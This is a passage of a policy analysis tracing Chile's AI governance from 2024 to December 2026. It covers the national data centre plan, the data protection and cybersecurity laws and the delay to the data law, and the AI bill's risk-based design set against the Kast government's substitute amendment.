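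Rules on algorithmic transparency are no stricter. Guerra (2026), in *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno*, a briefing from Chile's congressional library, examined guidance for the public administration, ethical criteria for the courts and standards for disclosing algorithms, which relate to the work of the Council for Transparency. He found that Chile had taken a gradual, sector-by-sector approach, relying on official letters, codes of ethics and recommendations instead of systematic legislation. In April 2026, Chile still relied mostly on the soft rules that UNESCO had recommended as a stopgap.

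The state can make purchasing terms compulsory, as it has for data centre services. ChileCompra and the government's digital secretariat updated the standard terms for these services in 2024 and 2025, with clauses on security and continuity of service. Agencies must use these terms, and rulings by the Comptroller General, who checks whether the administration acts legally, reinforced the obligation.

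### Data centres

The government took up both of UNESCO's requests, easier permits and a study of environmental effects, in its National Data Centre Plan of December 2024. The plan grew largely out of economic policy. The Ministry of Science had joined a cabinet group on growth and employment in December 2023, and the group chose data centres as an investment priority. The ministry does not mention UNESCO in its account of the plan's origins.

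Data centre capacity rose from 35 megawatts in 2013 to 198 in 2023, and the ministry knew of 30 further projects up to 2028, worth about US$4.1 billion. The ministry counted 35 centres in central Chile, while UNESCO found 15 in the whole country. New construction may explain some of the difference, but the ministry and UNESCO probably also define data centres differently.

At public meetings in 2024, neighbourhood associations and environmental groups raised the issue of water and electricity use and asked for better information. Officials also studied Ireland and the Netherlands, where rapid, unplanned building had overloaded power grids and turned residents against the industry. The plan's nine measures include a digital map that combines more than 80 variables, such as energy supply, protected areas and natural hazards, to show where new data centres would do the least harm.

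Progress was slower on environmental measures than on permits. The ministry published a guide to the main permits in September 2025. A consultancy prepared Chile's first technical criteria for assessing the environmental impact of data centres, covering energy, cooling water, noise and electronic waste, and the environmental assessment service planned to publish them in January 2026. The voluntary agreement with the industry on water, energy and emissions had only reached preliminary talks. Investors therefore got help before the environmental measures were in place, though this did less damage than it might have because the guide explains existing permits and does not relax them.

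### Delivery by March 2026

The ministries had promised to complete the hundred measures with a 2026 deadline before President Gabriel Boric's term ended in March of that year, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026* (2024). In its handover chapter on the policy, MinCiencia describes many achievements but does not give the number of measures completed, either of the hundred or of all 177, and reports no evaluation of the policy. The lack of a count makes the low priority UNESCO gave to early evaluation look worse.

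Coordination improved. The network of officials responsible for AI grew to cover 18 ministries and services, with regular progress reports, and a council of ministers for AI met for the first time in 2025. But these arrangements were fragile, and MinCiencia advised its successors to formalize the network so that it would survive a change of government. It also proposed a new Action Plan for 2026–28 with better measures of progress.

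Work on computing power was further behind. In April 2025 the state chose two projects to build supercomputing centres for AI, one led by the University of Chile and the other by the company Tecnoera. Each could receive up to US$7 million, and at least a tenth of the capacity was to go to public bodies. When the ministry wrote its handover report, neither project had received any money or started work.

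The policy's first objective is to develop AI skills in the school system. Valdivia (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial en los planes de mejoramiento educativo*, analysed the 2025 improvement plans of 6,221 schools and found that only 1.1%, or about 70 schools, explicitly mentioned generative AI. Teachers and pupils were already using such tools daily. Schools can teach AI without including it in their improvement plans, so the figure does not measure teaching, but it suggests that the national policy had barely affected how schools plan.

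### The policy under the new government

President José Antonio Kast took office on 11 March 2026, the day before ChileCompra published Directive 44. In August the science ministry, under Ximena Lincolao, announced six priority areas for 2026–2030 (Arriaza, 2026, *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030*). Lincolao said Chile had to create with AI, not just consume it. That aim is compatible with the 2024 policy, which also promotes research and local development. Her break with earlier policy is sharper over the AI bill, which she set out to rewrite.

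In November Lincolao signed an agreement with OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, to bring AI into state services. She called Chile the first Latin American country with such a direct collaboration, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026). Puranoticia's *Ministra Lincolao defiende acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026) reported that two days later she said the agreement involved no exchange of data and was meant to develop "a solid strategy" for modernisation. The Comptroller General's office asked the ministry for details, according to CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* (2026).

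The agreement is in tension with the previous government's approach, which treated reducing dependence on foreign technology as one of the policy's main purposes. It could also test the purchasing guidance. If the agreement leads to contracts, Directive 44 recommends an ethical, legal and technical assessment before any tender, but it is not binding on the ministry.

Lincolao has changed the direction of AI policy but, as far as is known, has not repealed the 2024 text. The decree gives the text effect until 2031, so it appears to remain formally in force. It is much less certain that the ministries still carry out its 177 measures.

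## The data protection, cybersecurity and AI laws

UNESCO's first recommendation was to speed up two bills already in Congress, one on personal data and one on cybersecurity. Both became law in 2024, within UNESCO's deadline. UNESCO also wanted Chile to begin discussing an AI law. That bill was still in the Senate in December 2026, and the government had just proposed to replace its text.

### Two laws in 2024

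The cybersecurity framework law (No. 21,663) came first. The bill entered Congress in March 2022 and passed in December 2023, and the state gazette published the law on 8 April 2024. The law created a National Cybersecurity Agency, which began work in January 2025. Providers of essential services, such as electricity, water and telecommunications, must report serious incidents, starting with a first warning within three hours, and the agency can fine those that don't. The law does not regulate AI specifically, but an operator that uses an AI system to run part of a power grid has the same duties for that system as for its other software.

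The data protection law (No. 21,719) took longer. A government had sent the bill to Congress in 2017, and the gazette published the law on 13 December 2024. It creates a Personal Data Protection Agency and closes the main gaps that UNESCO had found in the 1999 act:

- Organisations may collect only the data they need for a stated purpose.
- The most serious breaches carry fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units (UTM), about US$1.4 million at December 2026 values, and repeat offenders can pay more.
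- One authority supervises companies and most public bodies.
- People can object to decisions that a machine makes about them without human involvement, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such decisions, people can ask for an explanation and a human review.

The right to object matters most for AI, because it comes close to what the Recommendation says about decisions that affect people's rights. It does not fill every gap UNESCO found. A company does not have to tell customers they are chatting with a machine if no decision about them follows, and the law does not help someone harmed by an AI system that uses no personal data. The new law also keeps the broad definition of personal data that UNESCO had listed as a fault.

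UNESCO can claim little credit for either law, because both bills were well advanced when its consultants arrived.

### The data law's new start date

The data law gave organisations two years to prepare and was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. That year President Kast's government proposed a delay until December 2027. According to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), the bill left the law's obligations unchanged and was meant to give companies, public bodies and the new agency more time. The Senate's constitution committee unanimously backed the idea in October. Former senator Felipe Harboe suggested phasing the law in and keeping its substantive rules in force.

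Senators then shortened the delay, and by late October the proposed date was October 2027, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* (2026). The Chamber of Deputies approved the delay in November, and on 19 November El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) described the bill as ready to become law. 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) gives the new date as 15 October 2027.

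Congress therefore approved a delay before the law was due to take effect, though a shorter one than the government wanted. For the new date to apply in time, the president still had to promulgate the bill and the gazette had to publish it before 1 December.

Almost two years after the law's publication, the agency was far from ready, and its governing council still had no members. The delay bill provides for appointing the council early, and the government's proposal also enlarged it from three members to five. The president appoints the members with the agreement of two thirds of the Senate. *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), a column in the same newspaper, El Mostrador, argued that the extra ten and a half months make sense only if the government uses them to appoint the council, set up the agency and publish its guidance on time. With the delay, Chileans will not have the right to challenge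 automated decisions until four years after the readiness report.

### Two AI bills become one

Members of Congress filed a motion for an AI law (bulletin 15869-19) before UNESCO's consultants held their first workshop. Facultad de Medicina UC's *Minuta Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial y Robotica* (2023) gives the filing date as 24 April 2023. The motion proposed a legal framework for developing, selling and using AI systems, based on the European Union's draft AI regulation.

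President Boric's government sent its own bill (16821-19) to the Chamber on 7 May 2024, five days after the launch of the updated AI policy. The bill's explanatory message (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República*, 2024) begins its account of the background with UNESCO, stating that Chile "is the first country in the world to implement the RAM". It says the results led to the update of the AI policy and to "the need to move forward with various regulatory initiatives".

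This is the strongest official statement that the assessment led to the AI bill, but it is weak evidence. The message cites no finding from the readiness report that called for a particular rule. On the next page, it attributes the policy update instead to the rapid advance of the technology. It also lists other sources for the bill, including a Senate working group of more than 120 professionals and the Chamber's work on the 2023 motion.

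According to the message, the bill adopts risk-based regulation, in which rules become stricter as the possible harm grows, "in a similar way to the European AI Act". Seven of the bill's eight general principles match the European expert group's list, which the 2024 policy had also used, and the eighth is consumer protection. The government presented the bill as drawing on European rules and on UNESCO and OECD principles, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024).

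The bill sorts uses of AI into four classes:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The bill bans seven kinds of system, among them those that manipulate people subliminally into harming themselves, collect faces indiscriminately from the internet, or infer emotions at work and in schools.
- **High risk.** These systems could seriously harm health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers. Operators may use them if they manage risks throughout the system's life, govern the training data, keep records and provide human oversight. The Ministry of Science would list the systems in a regulation, on the advice of a new technical council.
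- **Limited risk.** People must know that they are interacting with a machine.
- **No evident risk.** This covers everything else.

Two of the bans are narrower than the Recommendation calls for. The bill prohibits live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, but exempts police and prosecutors when they use it to prevent, detect or investigate crime. These are the bodies most likely to want mass surveillance, so the exemption removes much of the protection. The bill bans social scoring only if it leads to harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment, but UNESCO's consultants had left social scoring out of their proposal for Chile altogether.

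### What the Chamber changed

The Chamber merged the government's bill with the 2023 motion. Its science committee heard more than 35 companies, public bodies, academics and other groups in 2023 and 2024, and the government amended its proposal five times. The Chamber passed the merged bill in late 2025. The bill had 18 permanent articles when it reached the Senate, down from 32, according to *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, an analysis from Chile's Universidad Católica (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025).

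Deputies kept the bill's four risk classes. According to CADE Project's *Chile’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*, they added a duty to label synthetic audio, images, video and text, and widened the role of the Council for Transparency. They dropped the technical council, which the ministry had relied on for the permanent advice UNESCO recommended.

Accounts conflict on who would enforce the law. CADE Project reports that a dedicated enforcement authority was also dropped from the bill. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026), citing the Senate, describes a body that would supervise compliance, audit high-risk systems and impose fines of up to 20,000 UTM, the same ceiling as in the data law. The 2024 text had assigned enforcement to the data protection agency rather than to a new body just for AI.

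Deputies also removed a copyright exception that the government had wanted. It would have let developers analyse large collections of protected works, as they do when they train AI models, without the owners' permission. SCD (2026), a Chilean society that manages musicians' rights, says the exception was first narrowed to non-commercial research, then deleted after a committee rejected it unanimously. In May 2026 the society was fighting a similar article in a new proposal.

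The "digital integrity" bill (17795-19) is separate from the AI bill, although headlines have described both as regulating AI. It deals with deepfakes, which are realistic imitations of a person's image, body or voice. UNESCO had not recommended such a law. The Chamber approved the bill in general with 128 votes in July 2026, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026), and had passed it by late August. The bill would create a right over one's image, body and voice that continues after death, so heirs could act against an unauthorised recreation, according to Inversor Latam's *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (2026).

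### The government's new text

In August 2026, Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill "incongruous" and objected that it followed European legislation centred on preventing risks and prohibiting uses. She announced a substitute amendment, a proposal to replace the text of a bill already in Congress. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that her alternative drew on the approaches of the United States and Singapore, which try to encourage investment and innovation.

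In October Lincolao told Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*, that the choice between innovation and safety was a false dilemma and that the debate could not be fearful, "because fear paralyses". She accepted that AI would increase unemployment, but saw training as the answer. She planned a flexible framework law without risk categories. According to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), she warned that a country that only observes is a passenger, and wanted to enable development, testing and experimentation "at all levels".

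Lincolao missed her own late-September deadline for the text, and in November the Ministry of Finance, Kast's advisers and the ministry that handles the president's legislation objected to her draft. According to Cooperativa's *“Pasada de máquina” de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026), one reason was a tax break that would have let technology firms write off the full cost of an investment at once. T13's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Finance rejected the tax break.

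The government filed its substitute amendment to the AI bill on Friday, 4 December. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe it as a framework law that lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation, focuses on the state, and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws. Tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works remain for later debate. Minister Lincolao said the text "enshrines the freedom to innovate".

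The table compares the three texts with the seven elements UNESCO proposed for an AI law and with its separate advice on sandboxes. A dash marks a point that the press accounts of the amendment do not cover.

| UNESCO's proposal | Government bill, 2024 | Chamber's version, 2025 | Substitute amendment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People know they face a machine; high-risk systems are understandable | Adds labels for synthetic content | – |
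| Impact assessment | Continuous risk assessment for high-risk systems | Stricter duties for high-risk systems | No prior authorisation |
| Accountability | Fines and civil liability | Fines up to 20,000 UTM | Penalties under other laws |
| Banned uses | Seven kinds of system | Bans kept | Announced without risk categories |
| Non-discrimination | General principle and specific bans | Principles kept | – |
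| Standards | Security and record-keeping requirements | Draws on UNESCO and OECD recommendations | – |
| Independent body | Data protection agency | Accounts conflict | – |
| Sandboxes | Any state body, in its own field | Kept | Testing is a stated aim |

The 2024 bill comes closest to UNESCO's list. It also settles some questions about sandboxes that UNESCO had left open. Each public body could run a sandbox in its own field, under a plan agreed with the participating firm and for a limited time before the product goes on sale. A firm that kept to the plan could avoid administrative penalties but would still have to pay for any harm to others. Smaller companies would get priority.

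### The argument over the European model

Amunátegui and his co-authors, two law professors and a mathematician, had already made a more detailed case than Lincolao's against the European model in December 2025, before Kast took office. They argue that general-purpose models have made it impossible to classify risk by function, and that the bill treats very different systems alike, regulating some too much and others too little. They also doubt that Chile can copy Europe, which already had strong data protection and cybersecurity rules and has far more money to supervise companies. They prefer regulation by sector, with general technical standards for building models.

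The argument about classification is only partly convincing. The 2024 bill classifies AI by use, so the same model could carry no evident risk when it drafts an advertisement and high risk when it screens job applicants. The duties would depend on what the user does with it. This approach works less well for the company that built the model, because the bill also places duties on providers, who may not know how customers will use their products.

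The argument about supervision is stronger. The 2024 bill relied on a data protection agency that still had no council in late 2026. If Congress had passed the bill quickly, there would have been no working agency to enforce its bans and duties.

There is less evidence that European rules hold back innovation. Amunátegui and colleagues cite warnings that companies will face higher costs and launch products elsewhere, but the European law was still being phased in when they wrote, so its effects were hard to measure. The United States is also an inconsistent model for a law with few restrictions, since California adopted rules for developers of large AI models in 2025.

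Aldo Valle, the science minister when the bill passed the Chamber, had already answered the charge that it was hostile to innovation. He took it as given that Chile would use AI and said the question was "under which rules it will be used". He argued that the bill would protect rights, leave room to innovate and build public trust. The text partly supports him, since it exempts most open-source components, as well as pre-market research that respects fundamental rights. The government's message describes no general licensing system, so Lincolao's promise of AI without prior authorisation changes less than it seems to. The bigger changes are the loss of the risk categories and of the bill's own penalties.

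Experts warned in the newspaper La Tercera in September that the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected (Corvalán, 2026, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*). Leaving penalties to other laws works only if those laws cover the harm, and UNESCO had found no Chilean law that dealt with harm from AI. The data protection law fills part of that gap, but the government has asked to postpone it. Until October 2027, someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm would have to rely on consumer law, banking rules or an ordinary lawsuit.

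Supporters of the 2024 bill can cite Ramos's foreword to the readiness report and its second recommendation, on an AI law. Lincolao can cite the third, on sandboxes, and its warning about overregulation. Her focus on the state also fits the report's advice on public purchasing and guidelines for officials. But UNESCO proposed sandboxes alongside binding rules, so the report supports her case for experimentation much better than her case against risk categories.

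### The bill in the Senate

On 26 October 2026, the Senate's science committee unanimously approved the existing bill in general and sent it to the full Senate without waiting for the amendment. *Ley de IA en Chile* (Gandolfi, 2026) points out that such a vote supports the idea of having a law but settles none of its articles. The unanimity therefore shows that these senators want to regulate AI, but not that they favour the European approach.

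The committee proposed 4 December as the deadline for amendments, and the government filed its text that day. Senators now have to choose, article by article, between the Chamber's version and Lincolao's, or combine them. If they change the Chamber's text, the bill goes back to the Chamber, and there has been an election since the deputies passed it. If the two houses disagree, a joint committee has to find a compromise.
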